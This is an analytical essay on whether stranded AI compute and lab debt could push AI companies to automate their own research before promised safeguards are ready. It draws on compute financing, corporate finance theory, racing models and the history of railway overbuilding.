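# Stranded compute and the pressure on AI labs to automate their own research

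## The claim and the background needed to judge it

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies or divisions of companies that develop the most capable AI models. They depend on compute, meaning specialised chips and the computing time on them, which a lab needs to train a model and then to answer customers' requests. Somebody has to pay for compute before anyone knows how much it will earn. *AI’s $3 Trillion Build-Out Spurs Debt Boom and Creates New Risk* (Bloomberg, 2026) put the cost of AI data centres at more than $3 trillion, too much for even Amazon or Microsoft to fund from cash alone.

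Compute becomes stranded when it earns too little to cover what its owner spent on it or what its user promised to pay for it. *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that data centres and AI chips "may suddenly become stranded assets". The warning was about the economy, but stranded compute also raises a safety concern. A lab that cannot cover its compute bill from ordinary sales might hand its research over to AI systems, hoping to reach far more valuable models quickly, and might do so before the safeguards it promised are ready.

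### Who pays for compute

Chipmakers, chiefly Nvidia, design and sell the chips. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. They buy chips in bulk, use some themselves and in most cases rent out the rest. Their spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power supply and chips is called capital expenditure. Neoclouds are smaller firms that borrow money to buy Nvidia chips and rent them out. One of them, CoreWeave, has more than $50 billion in loans and lease obligations. Diamandis (2026) points out in *The AI Selloff Is a Debt Story* that CoreWeave's only income is the rent on its chips.

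Outside investors back all of these firms. For years, landlords paid for data centres with equity and debt and leased out the space (Fortune, 2025). The investors with claims on AI infrastructure now include pension funds, infrastructure investors and property trusts, according to Columbia Business School's summary of a paper by its professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, so the company using the compute often does not own it. Gradient Flow's *AI Can Win While Data Centers Lose* estimates that roughly a third of the build-out is financed with debt, much of it through leases and other structures that do not appear clearly in any one company's accounts.

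AI labs are the final tenants in this chain, and some are more exposed than others. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose search and advertising business can pay its bills. OpenAI and Anthropic must pay theirs with money from customers and investors, and some of those investors are also their suppliers. The AI Now Institute argues in *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse* that such circular deals, in which AI companies invest in and buy from one another, can distort decisions. Nvidia has discussed guaranteeing loans for OpenAI to build its own data centres, according to a news report that the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes.

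### How one deal spreads the risk

This example, with invented numbers and no running costs, shows how a deal can divide financial risk. A special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold certain assets and the debt on them, buys $10 billion of chips with $8 billion from lenders and $2 billion from its shareholders. An AI lab signs a take-or-pay contract, which commits it to paying $2.5 billion a year for five years whether or not it uses the capacity. The chipmaker adds a residual value guarantee, promising to make up the difference if the chips are worth less than $1 billion when the contract ends. If the lenders charge 7 percent interest and are repaid in equal yearly instalments over the five years, they receive about $1.95 billion a year and the shareholders keep $0.55 billion.

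Now suppose the lab earns only $1.5 billion a year from the chips. It still owes $2.5 billion a year, so it must find the other $1 billion from savings, new investors or other products. The other parties to the deal lose money only if the lab stops paying. The vehicle must then rent out ageing chips for whatever the market offers. Its shareholders bear the first $2 billion of losses, and the lenders bear any beyond that. Van Nieuwerburgh also concludes from real deals, including a data centre project linked to Meta with about $27 billion of debt, that this kind of finance moves risk around without reducing it. It can also make the risk hard to see, because some of the lab's commitments may be off-balance-sheet, meaning they are future payments that accounting rules do not yet count as debt.

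Lenders therefore care a great deal about the tenant. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave pays 7 percent on 96 percent of its debt because most of its signed customers have top credit ratings. Buyers of its plain bonds, which fund its next data centres, want 15 to 16 percent. At 15 percent, the lenders in the example would take about $2.39 billion a year. The shareholders would turn the deal down, because their $2 billion investment would return less than $0.6 billion over five years, plus chips with a guaranteed value of $1 billion.

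### Research that never leaves the lab

A lab can move compute from one use to another. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses as its reference case a lab that devotes 50 percent of its compute to making models more capable, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research. It also quotes Anthropic's description of its own compute as "a single, fungible pool". A lab with such a pool and disappointing sales could use its idle chips for research at little extra cost, since it owes the rent anyway. So far, though, demand for compute at Anthropic has exceeded what it had.

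Automated AI research means that AI systems design, run and interpret AI experiments. Much of AI research is software engineering, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains, so a model that fully automates software engineering speeds up work on its own successors. At the far end of that process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic does not claim to have reached that point, but it reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

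All of this can happen through internal deployment, the use of a model inside the lab that built it, without a public release. A model can write code and run experiments for its makers for months before customers can use it, so launch dates are weak evidence about the claim. Better evidence would be when a lab lets a model work on its successor and how closely people supervise that work.

A safety framework is a set of rules that a lab publishes for itself, stating which safeguards must be in place before it develops or uses more dangerous models. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which those rules require stronger safeguards. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might soon reach its framework's threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company said that no existing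 model had crossed this threshold, but admitted that it had failed to notice an earlier speed-up in time.

### The claim in five links

The claim that stranded compute pushes labs to automate research too early is a chain:

1. Payments for compute are fixed, so a lab owes them whether or not its models sell.
2. The hardware loses value quickly, so delay is expensive.
3. The risk of a shortfall reaches the people who decide what a lab does.
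4. Those people see automated AI research as a way to earn enough.
5. They therefore act before the safeguards in their safety framework are ready.

This chain of claims sounds more probable than it is when told as a story. If each of the five links had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 17 percent chance of holding (0.7^5).

The contracts determine how fixed the payments are. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, but a commitment with an exit clause is a much smaller obligation than its stated total.

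Loss of value is harder to see because chips have two lifespans. Useful life is the number of years over which a company's accounts spread the cost of an asset, and depreciation is the part charged against profit each year. Economic life is the number of years for which the asset earns more than it costs to run. If a company buys chips for $10 billion and assigns them a useful life of six years, it reports depreciation of about $1.67 billion a year. If their economic life is only four years, the real cost is $2.5 billion a year. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that such gaps keep reported costs artificially low for three to six years. Lenders are also exposed, because some borrowers pledge chips as collateral. Investment Executive's *The AI buildout has entered its debt era* warns that older chips can lose value rapidly once Nvidia or its rival AMD releases a new design. A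 lab that rents chips bears this loss only while its contract ties it to the old ones, after which the owner bears it.

Perhaps the most doubtful step in the chain is whether the risk reaches the people in charge. The loss may stop with a neocloud or its lenders, and some labs have built defences against their own investors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, describes several. The company must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and a company belonging to the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* nevertheless predicts that a listing will force a choice between that structure and obligations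 to shareholders. Fortune (2026), reporting on a Harvard Law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, counts only three companies, including Anthropic, that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors within a for-profit structure. Of the other two, one failed spectacularly and the other has already been through a major crisis. Voting control protects directors from dismissal, but if the company needs new money, they still have to listen to whoever can supply it.

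David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (October 2025) that "nothing short of AGI will be enough" to repay the spending. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) He thought that Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave were betting on AGI, while Microsoft and Amazon were content to sell what already worked. He also believed that progress was slowing, but large gains in coding and mathematics in 2026 have since contradicted that. Automated research therefore looks like a more believable way to repay the spending now than it did then.

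Pressure for profit could equally push a lab towards advertising and subscriptions. The essay *Finance and AI Timelines* treats OpenAI's valuation as mostly a bet on profits like those of Facebook and Instagram, and predicts an investor revolt if the company does not move in that direction.

*AI's debt colony* (2026), a post on a personal blog, comes closest to the full claim in what it says about haste. It compares the build-out to a sixteenth-century colony in Venezuela, where settlers who owed the Welser banking family for their food and horses hunted for gold and never built farms. It argues that AI's debts also select "against caution", because safety research that might delay a product threatens the balance sheet. Its evidence is a run of resignations and disbanded safety teams, which rivalry between labs could explain equally well. Jan Leike, one of those who left OpenAI, complained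 of "shiny products" and did not mention creditors. The post also leaves out automated research. Nobody appears to have argued for all five links together.

### Three rival accounts

Competition would produce the same haste even if the labs had no debt. Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* imagines a person who controls the world's only AI company and knows that AI will matter as much as the internet did. That person would build slowly, wait for revenue, and avoid committing to years of spending on data centres whose design might soon be out of date. If labs are less patient because they have rivals, then competition causes both the long contracts and the haste, and finding that the most indebted labs are also the hastiest would be weak evidence that debt causes haste.

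The labs themselves favour competition as the explanation for their haste. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the OpenAI Charter's concern about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". When Anthropic loosened its safety policy, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026). The company denied giving in to market pressure. These statements deserve somewhat less weight because a company would rather attribute its haste to rivals than to creditors. A comparison with Google DeepMind, which has a rich parent company, is more useful. If competition is the whole explanation, DeepMind should hurry as much as a lab with large bills and no such parent.

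A glut of compute might also slow the labs down. Diamandis reported at the end of October 2026 that shares in CoreWeave and another neocloud, Nebius, had fallen more than 30 percent in a month. He also quoted Elon Musk's view that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. A lab that cannot get new chips cannot run larger experiments, and nervous investors may want research cut first. But owners of chips already in place will rent them out for anything above running costs, which makes research cheaper for a lab that still has cash. On the glut account, a lab in trouble cuts research, whereas on the five-link account it gambles on more.

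Labs may also automate research simply because they believe in it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", his term for recursive self-improvement, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. By his figures, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion, and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. Its commitments are several times larger than its cash, but it is not about to run out of money. If belief is the cause, labs should have started automating before they owed much, and should continue even if their debts were paid off. Finance could still affect the timing, because a lab that owes $2.5 billion a year for idle chips would lose $1.25 billion by waiting six months for a safeguard.

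## What economic theory predicts about debt, ageing chips and delay

Disappointing returns on AI infrastructure could create "pressure to accelerate automation in order to validate prior investment expectations", according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026). The paper offers no model of how this would happen, and economists have a standard objection. Money that a firm has already spent, or owes whatever happens, should not affect its choice between two courses of action, because neither choice changes those amounts.

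The lab that owes $2.5 billion a year for idle chips, for example, pays $1.25 billion over six months whether it waits for a safeguard or goes ahead at once. The cost of waiting is therefore what the chips would have earned in those six months, rather than the bill. Those earnings could be far more than $1.25 billion or almost nothing.

A theorem by Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller generalises the sunk-cost objection. It holds that a firm's value does not depend on how the firm splits its funding between debt and shares, provided the split does not alter the cash the business brings in. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) argued that this condition fails because debt changes what the people running a firm choose to do. The weak spot in the sunk-cost objection is the phrase "whatever happens", because a lab that goes bankrupt does not pay its bills in full.

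### Gambling with the lenders' money

Jensen and Meckling observed that nobody would lend $100 million to a business whose owner had put in $10,000. The owner would favour projects with a small chance of an enormous payoff, because he would keep most of the gains while his creditors bore most of the losses. They compared it to playing poker with borrowed money. Economists call this behaviour risk-shifting. It is caused by limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they put into a company.

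In a hypothetical case, a lab owes $10 billion, due in a year, and must choose between two plans. Under the careful plan, it will certainly be worth $11 billion. Under the hasty plan, it automates its research before its safeguards are ready, which gives it a 30 percent chance of being worth $25 billion and a 70 percent chance of being worth $2 billion. The hasty plan is worth $8.9 billion on average, $2.1 billion less than the careful plan, so an owner without debts would choose the careful one. With the debt, the careful plan leaves shareholders $1 billion, while the hasty plan leaves them an average of $4.5 billion (30 percent of $15 billion). Shareholders therefore gain $3.5 billion on average from choosing the hasty plan, while the lenders' expected repayment falls from $10 billion to $4.4 billion.

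The shareholders' choice depends on the size of the debt relative to the firm. If this lab owed less than $5 billion, its shareholders would prefer the careful plan too. The theory therefore predicts that debt, however large, will push shareholders towards the riskier plan only if the lab may be unable to repay it. Debt also reduces what shareholders stand to lose in a disaster. If one wiped out the lab, a debt-free owner would lose a firm worth $11 billion, while the indebted shareholders would lose only their $1 billion stake, and neither would pay for harm to the public beyond that.

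The Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026), which serves central banks, noted that the share prices of AI firms had risen far beyond what pricing in the debt market implied. This gap is roughly what one would expect if investors think AI has a small chance of a very large payoff, because the gains would go to shareholders rather than lenders. It does not show that anyone is gambling at the lenders' expense.

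Lenders can also anticipate the hasty plan, in which case they will pay only $4.4 billion (leaving interest aside) for a promise of $10 billion. They then lose nothing on average, and the owners bear the $2.1 billion of waste. As Jensen and Meckling noted, this gives owners a reason to limit their own choices before they borrow. Risk-shifting happens only when lenders did not foresee the gamble or could not stop it. In AI, lenders may be unusually likely to fail to foresee it, since a five-year contract signed when a lab sold chatbots can still be running when automated research becomes possible.

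### Safety work that mostly benefits creditors

Debt can also make a firm invest too little, a problem known as debt overhang. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, considered a firm deciding whether to invest while it still owes money. Without debt, the firm invests whenever the result is worth more than the outlay. With debt, creditors are paid first, so the shareholders who fund the investment gain only if the result exceeds the outlay plus the debt. Suppose $1 billion of safety work makes possible a product worth $4 billion. A debt-free lab does the work, but a lab that owes $3.5 billion does not, because its shareholders would put in $1 billion and get back $500 million.

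Myers applied the debt overhang argument to new projects and also to maintenance, marketing, staff training, and research and development, all of which a firm can cut at its discretion. This is a problem for the claim that debt speeds up automated research. Taken alone, debt overhang predicts that an indebted lab will spend too little on all of these, including research.

Together, debt overhang and risk-shifting should tilt an indebted lab against spending that prevents losses and towards spending with a small chance of a very large payoff. A lab might have assets worth $9 billion, debts of $10 billion, and two possible projects that each cost its shareholders $1 billion. One is safety work that will certainly add $1.5 billion to the lab's value. The other is an automated research programme with a 10 percent chance of adding $15 billion, which is also worth $1.5 billion on average. The safety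 work lifts the lab's value to $10.5 billion, of which shareholders keep $0.5 billion, so they refuse it. The research programme gives them a 10 percent chance of keeping $14 billion, which is worth $1.4 billion on average, so they accept it.

Myers showed that the distortion disappears if the debt falls due before the firm has to decide whether to invest. The creditors then either receive their money or take over the firm, and whoever owns it makes the sensible investment. The distortion remains when the debt falls due after the decision. A lab with four years left on a take-or-pay contract cannot clear that obligation before it decides about a safeguard that takes six months.

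In principle, the loan agreement could require the firm to make every worthwhile investment. Myers thought this hopeless because only the managers can estimate what an investment is worth, and they would have every reason to underestimate it. Long and Malitz add that covenants, the conditions attached to a loan, work only where lenders can observe the firm's investment opportunities, and work badly for intangible, firm-specific ones. Much safety work is of that kind. Hackbarth and Mauer (2009) find that the order in which creditors are paid can help resolve the conflict. A lab might, for instance, fund safety work with new debt that has priority over its older debts.

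### Why lenders might hold a lab back

A lender is repaid the same amount whether a lab does well or changes the world, so it prefers the plan most likely to repay the loan. Jensen and Meckling describe the terms lenders usually set to protect repayment, which include limits on dividends and further borrowing, minimum levels of working capital, and audited accounts. They also mention that creditors with too much control could force a firm into projects that are too safe, though people worried about hasty automation would prefer that to too much risk.

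Lenders can also stop lending. In Myers's model, a firm can borrow only up to a limit, whatever interest rate it offers. Offering a higher rate can even reduce the credit available, because larger promised payments make the firm less likely to invest well. A lab in trouble may reach that limit before it can fund a gamble.

*Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) treats debt as a remedy for bad decisions by managers. Managers who hold more cash than they can profitably invest tend to conflict with shareholders over how to use it. Regular debt payments reduce the cash they control. On this view, the labs to worry about are those with little debt and a great deal of investors' money, because nobody can stop their managers from pursuing a favourite project.

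But lenders restrain spending, which is only loosely connected to danger. A creditor who wants repayment within five years may be glad to see revenue arrive sooner. Lenders can use a covenant to cap next year's chip purchases far more easily than they can dictate how closely researchers supervise a model's experiments. Jensen and Meckling concluded that, to protect themselves completely, lenders would need terms covering most of the firm's operations and would practically have to manage the firm. Suppliers that also own shares in a lab, as in AI's circular deals, share in any gains and have even less reason to object.

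### Managers and the current share price

Investors can put pressure on a firm even if it has no debt. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, studied managers who care about today's share price, perhaps because they will soon sell shares or because the company must issue new ones. Such managers can raise this year's profit by skipping investments that would have paid off later. Investors cannot see exactly how much of the profit came from skipped investments, but they know that managers do this and discount the reported profit accordingly. If a manager made those investments anyway, investors would still discount the profit and undervalue the firm. Managers therefore skip worthwhile investments even though investors are not misled.

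The effect can be large. Suppose that investors discount the future at 10 percent a year, that managers will sell a tenth of their shares this year, and that each extra dollar of profit leads investors to expect 25 cents more in every future year. The extra dollar then raises the value of the shares by $2.50. Managers gain $1.25, which is the dollar itself, paid out as a dividend, plus a tenth of the $2.50. They bear only nine-tenths of whatever the firm loses next year. Under Stein's formula, they will sacrifice up to $1.53 of next year's profit for one more dollar now, compared with $1.10 if they meant to keep all their shares.

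Stein's effect grows when a firm lacks the cash to pay for its own investments and has to sell shares, which is the usual position of a lab with large fixed bills. The effect falls mainly on "invisible" investments, which investors cannot easily tell from high operating costs. Managers have little to gain by cutting a factory, because investors can see it. For a lab, the data centre is like the factory, and an extra two months of testing before a model starts work is like the invisible investment.

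Stein thought the problem was weaker for start-ups, because investors betting on a product that does not exist yet learn little from this year's profit. AI labs could still face it if their investors judge them on something other than profit. Aghion and Stein (2008) examined firms that choose between pursuing growth and pursuing profit margins, when the stock market can shift its emphasis from one to the other. A lab whose investors reward growth has reason to raise growth, and one whose investors reward progress towards self-improving AI has reason to show them progress. If those investors came to care about margins instead, the same pressure would favour cuts to research.

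Jensen disputed the whole idea. He held that investors see through inflated earnings, and that managers become short-sighted when they own too little stock or misunderstand what moves its price. Stein conceded that the dispute is hard to settle from company accounts, because the investments most likely to be cut are the ones that accounts record worst. Accident and maintenance records, which exist for airlines and nuclear plants, may be better evidence.

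### What a six-month pause costs

Chips that sit idle for six months lose six months of their working life. The sunk-cost objection doesn't apply to this loss, because it is a loss of future use. An owner with no debts bears it just as much as one who has borrowed every dollar.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 1-gigawatt (GW) campus costs about $41 billion. For a campus a fifth of that size, it puts the computing equipment at $5.6 billion, the building at $2.2 billion and the extra power infrastructure at $0.4 billion. Scaling these figures up to 1 GW gives about $28 billion for computing equipment and $13 billion for buildings and power infrastructure. The other inputs below are illustrative assumptions: debt covers 70 percent of the cost at 6 percent interest, the buildings and power infrastructure last 20 years, and every asset loses value evenly over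 its life.

| Cost over six months | Chips last six years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of computing equipment | $2.33 billion | $4.67 billion |
| Depreciation of buildings and power supply | $0.33 billion | $0.33 billion |
| Interest | $0.86 billion | $0.86 billion |
| Total | about $3.5 billion | about $5.9 billion |

A cost model from the research group Epoch AI gives figures of the same order. It puts the yearly cost of a 1 GW data centre, including electricity, staff and taxes, at about $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three.

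Interest is the smallest significant part of these totals, and it may be even smaller than estimated. In an earlier draft, Van Nieuwerburgh puts debt at 70 to 80 percent of the cost of buildings and power infrastructure, but writes that cloud companies pay for computing equipment largely with their own money. If debt covered 75 percent of the buildings and power supply and none of the computing equipment, six months of interest would be about $0.3 billion, and the totals would fall to roughly $3.0 billion and $5.3 billion. The totals depend far more on the life of the chips, which analysts disagree about, than on how the chips were financed.

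The campus costs $3.5 billion or $5.9 billion for six months whatever it does, so neither figure is the price of a six-month pause in research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* discusses, among other proposals, a pause on improving frontier models during which all compute serves customers. Such a pause costs the difference between what the research would have been worth and what customers pay. If six months of research on the campus would be worth $6 billion and customers would pay $5 billion after running costs, the pause costs $1 billion. If they would pay only $2 billion, it costs $4 billion. Depreciation and interest are the same in either case, so they don't affect the calculation.

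The difference grows with the amount of compute moved to customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that the value of customer services rises with the square root of the compute behind them, to capture diminishing returns. If a lab that normally gives customers 45 percent of its compute gave them all of it, it would supply 2.2 times as much compute, but the services would be worth only about 1.5 times as much. One lab may have even more to move, since its accounts for 2026, as reported in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, show that serving paying customers took no more than 27 percent of what it spent on compute. The paper also cites a warning in Anthropic's share filing that changing needs could leave the company with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits it poorly. A cluster designed for training might earn little from customers.

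Growing compute, by contrast, favours delay. In the scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a lab's compute doubles every six months, so a lab that started a year late could follow the same research path, still a year behind, with one eighth of its compute instead of the usual half. That would leave more compute for customers or safety work. But the lab has to keep buying or renting new chips throughout, so the advantage goes to labs that can still raise money, while a lab that has run out of credit would have the same ageing chips a year later.

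### When compute is spare

A lab with idle chips that it can't sublet at a decent price could automate its research without pressure from lenders, shareholders or anyone else. The main extra cost of using them is electricity, which on Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and consumption comes to about $0.3 billion over six months for a 1 GW data centre, less than a tenth of the $3.5 billion in the table. At that cost, the lab can easily justify research that was not worth the full price of compute.

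Automated research is well suited to using spare capacity, because AI researchers can use extra compute by thinking for longer. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, ran Anthropic's Opus 5.0 with different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning made better use of the compute used for experiments. In the most extreme version, the model had to keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) or the current experiment had finished. Compared with the model's highest normal setting, this was 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute and cost 53 percent more in total. The margin of error ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so this last increase in reasoning may not have improved efficiency. A lab paying market prices for compute might well decline it, but it is worth trying on chips that would otherwise be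 switched off.

Cheap compute also helps safety research, though perhaps less. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles its pace, while quadrupling the share for safety research makes learning only one and a half times as fast. In the model, half of the baseline progress on safety needs no dedicated compute. Nobody has measured these numbers, but if they are even roughly right, a glut of chips would speed up capability research more than safety research.

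Still, spare compute explains why a lab would do more automated research, but not why it would skip a safeguard, since the lab could run its safety tests on the idle chips too. The danger arises where safeguards need something spare chips can't supply, such as people to read the results or months of experience with a model. The incentive to use idle chips also doesn't depend on a lab being short of money, so it would apply to Google DeepMind as much as to a heavily indebted rival. It would not apply to a lab with more customers than it can serve, which is how Anthropic has described itself.

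### Racing without debt

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which teams hurry even without financial pressure. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its ability minus its safety, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

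When no team knows anyone's ability, cutting safety *s* by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but this matters to the team only if it wins, which happens in 1/*n* of cases. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and if this formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams know each other's abilities, their chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team with a close rival has the most to gain from cutting safety.

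Armstrong and colleagues did not include debt in their model, but it could raise a lab's enmity, *e*. A lab that would go bankrupt if a rival won has as much to fear from losing as from a disaster, so its *e* is close to 1. A lab with a rich parent company would survive second place, so its *e* would be lower. With two teams, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 50 percent. The model is highly simplified, but this result suggests that finance and rivalry could multiply each other's effects rather than being alternative explanations.

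Later models, which also leave out debt, reach bleaker results. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical number of rivals, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, so borrowing can speed up a race by paying for more compute, whatever the repayment terms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats AGI as a real option, an investment that a firm may make now or later. Uncertainty usually makes waiting worthwhile, but a contest with one big winner can remove that benefit and create what the paper calls a "suicide region", where firms deploy as fast as possible despite projected losses. The paper also finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment, which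 fits the earlier point about limited liability.

Gan estimates how much of the haste comes from rivalry, using a model that follows three labs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs cover that distance in 18 months, while labs under a common rule on research would take 69. The 18 months is an input taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the model's finding is how much longer the common rule would take. In the model, competition for the commercial prize accounts for 44 or 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, depending on how dangerous full speed is. Both percentages are averages over two ways of doing the calculation.

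Gan's labs have no debts but discount the future at 0.25 percent a month. Each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, so impatience alone would make it accept up to 0.75 percent of extra hazard, roughly the added chance of catastrophe, to finish a month sooner. To explain why the labs put half their compute into research, they must accept 8.3 percent, and in Gan's account the prize makes up the difference. With a discount rate of 15 percent a year, the low end of what buyers of CoreWeave's plain bonds demand, impatience would account for about 3.5 percent. That is a high estimate, since part of such a yield only compensates lenders for expected defaults. Rivalry would still be the larger force, but the cost of capital would no longer be negligible.

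In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that rivals do not always race. They model two profit-seeking firms that can each speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's models get ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and mutual restraint is. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen. Restraint is easier when firms discount the future less, and harder when they can hide new capabilities for a while, as a lab can when it uses a model only internally.

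Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that firms keep earning profits from their existing AI systems during a pause and that development has no direct cost. A lab whose fixed payments exceed its income would instead lose cash every month, and might have to end the pause before safety had caught up. A race that would stop if both labs could afford to pause might therefore continue because one of them lacks the money.

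Rivalry may also be why the debts exist. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) models firms competing for a few dominant positions and finds that they invest about 50 percent more than would be efficient, or around three times the efficient amount where demand responds less to price. Each firm rushes to commit money before its rivals do. Borrowing and circular stakes make this easier, but they also make a bust more likely if revenue disappoints. In this account, only a strong improvement in what the technology can produce keeps the boom going. That gives indebted firms a reason to hope for one, although the model does not include a choice about automating research. If the improvement does not come, firms have to sell specialised hardware into a falling market, and the bust is deeper if the boom was larger.

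## What happened after railways and fibre-optic networks were overbuilt

British railway companies in the 1840s, American railroads before the crises of 1873 and 1893, and telecom companies in the late 1990s all built much more capacity than customers would pay for soon enough. Their histories show what firms did when expensive assets earned too little, and parts of them help separate the effect of debt from the effect of rivalry. They cannot test the whole claim about AI labs, because none of these companies could have automated its own research.

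### The British railway mania

British railways were private companies, but each needed an act of Parliament, mainly to force landowners to sell. Until July 1845, a Railway Board examined proposals with a national network in mind. Parliament ignored more than a third of the board's recommendations, and after the board closed, it was more likely to approve lines without considering how they fit into the network. According to Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain*, some 1,263 new railways were trying to meet the November 1845 deadline for proposals. Railway construction took 5.7 percent of Britain's GDP in 1846, 6.7 percent in 1847 and 4.7 percent in 1848.

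The mathematician Odlyzko (2012) explains in *The Railway Mania* that an established railway company paid for its new branches by issuing new classes of shares and doing some borrowing. Almost all the money came from individuals, among them Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. Odlyzko estimates that the total, scaled to the size of the economy, would be $4 trillion or $5 trillion in the United States today. Shares carry no fixed interest, so a company whose trains ran half empty could cut its dividend instead of defaulting.

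Promoters had told investors that a new line would cost about £20,000 a mile to build and take in £2,000 a mile each year. But lines tended to cost 50 to 100 percent more and to take in £1,000 to £1,500. Every £100 invested brought in between £2.50 and £5 a year before running costs, instead of the £10 promised. The East Anglian Railway was one of the worst cases. Its promoters planned 87 miles of track for £764,400 and expected a yearly profit of £58,506, a return of 7.7 percent. They built 68 miles for £1,247,382. In 1855 the line took in £46,694. If running costs used up the share of revenue that the promoters had expected, the return was about 2.4 percent.

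Railway shares fell 64 percent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Dividends kept rising until 1847, when they reached 7.0 percent of invested capital, then fell to 2.7 percent by the end of 1850. Accounting helped hide the decline for a while. Odlyzko describes a company with 100 miles of track that is building another 200. Once 250 miles are open, it counts the profits from all of them but pays dividends only on the shares that funded 150, because shares in a new branch earn nothing until the whole branch opens. If each mile cost £20,000 and earned £1,000, the company would appear to earn 8.3 percent on its capital when the true figure was 5 percent at most. George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, committed outright fraud, but Odlyzko blames the losses on high costs and low revenues.

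Established companies expanded largely because they feared one another. Campbell and Turner calculated the shortest route between every pair of stations in the timetables of 1843 and 1850, then removed one stretch of line at a time to see whether passengers could still make the journey. The share of the established companies' routes that faced no competition from another company fell from 85 percent in 1843 to 66 percent in 1850. The companies most exposed to new rivals expanded the most, and they would have faced even more competition if they had not expanded. Larger networks also earned better returns in 1850, although the study has full-year profits for only 17 companies. Expansion was the sensible choice for each company even though it ruined returns across the industry, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma.

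The companies raised most of their money from shareholders and still overbuilt, which is evidence against debt as the main cause of haste. Rivalry also led some of them to commit to fixed payments. A large company could secure long-term use of a smaller line by guaranteeing the smaller line's shareholders a set dividend. If the line then earned less than the dividend, as many did in the downturn, the large company had to make up the difference from its other lines. An AI lab with a take-or-pay contract for chips it cannot use is in much the same position, because it must pay for them anyway.

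Historians disagree about whether investors should have known better. Odlyzko (2010) argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that trustworthy figures available at the time showed that demand would be too low. Campbell (2012), by contrast, argues in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* that investors predicted the next few dividends well but could not see further ahead. Campbell and Turner (2012) found from investor records, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, that railway insiders invested substantial sums of their own. People gambling with other people's money have little reason to risk so much of their own, so sincere optimism explains the mania better than the risk-shifting that Jensen and Meckling described.

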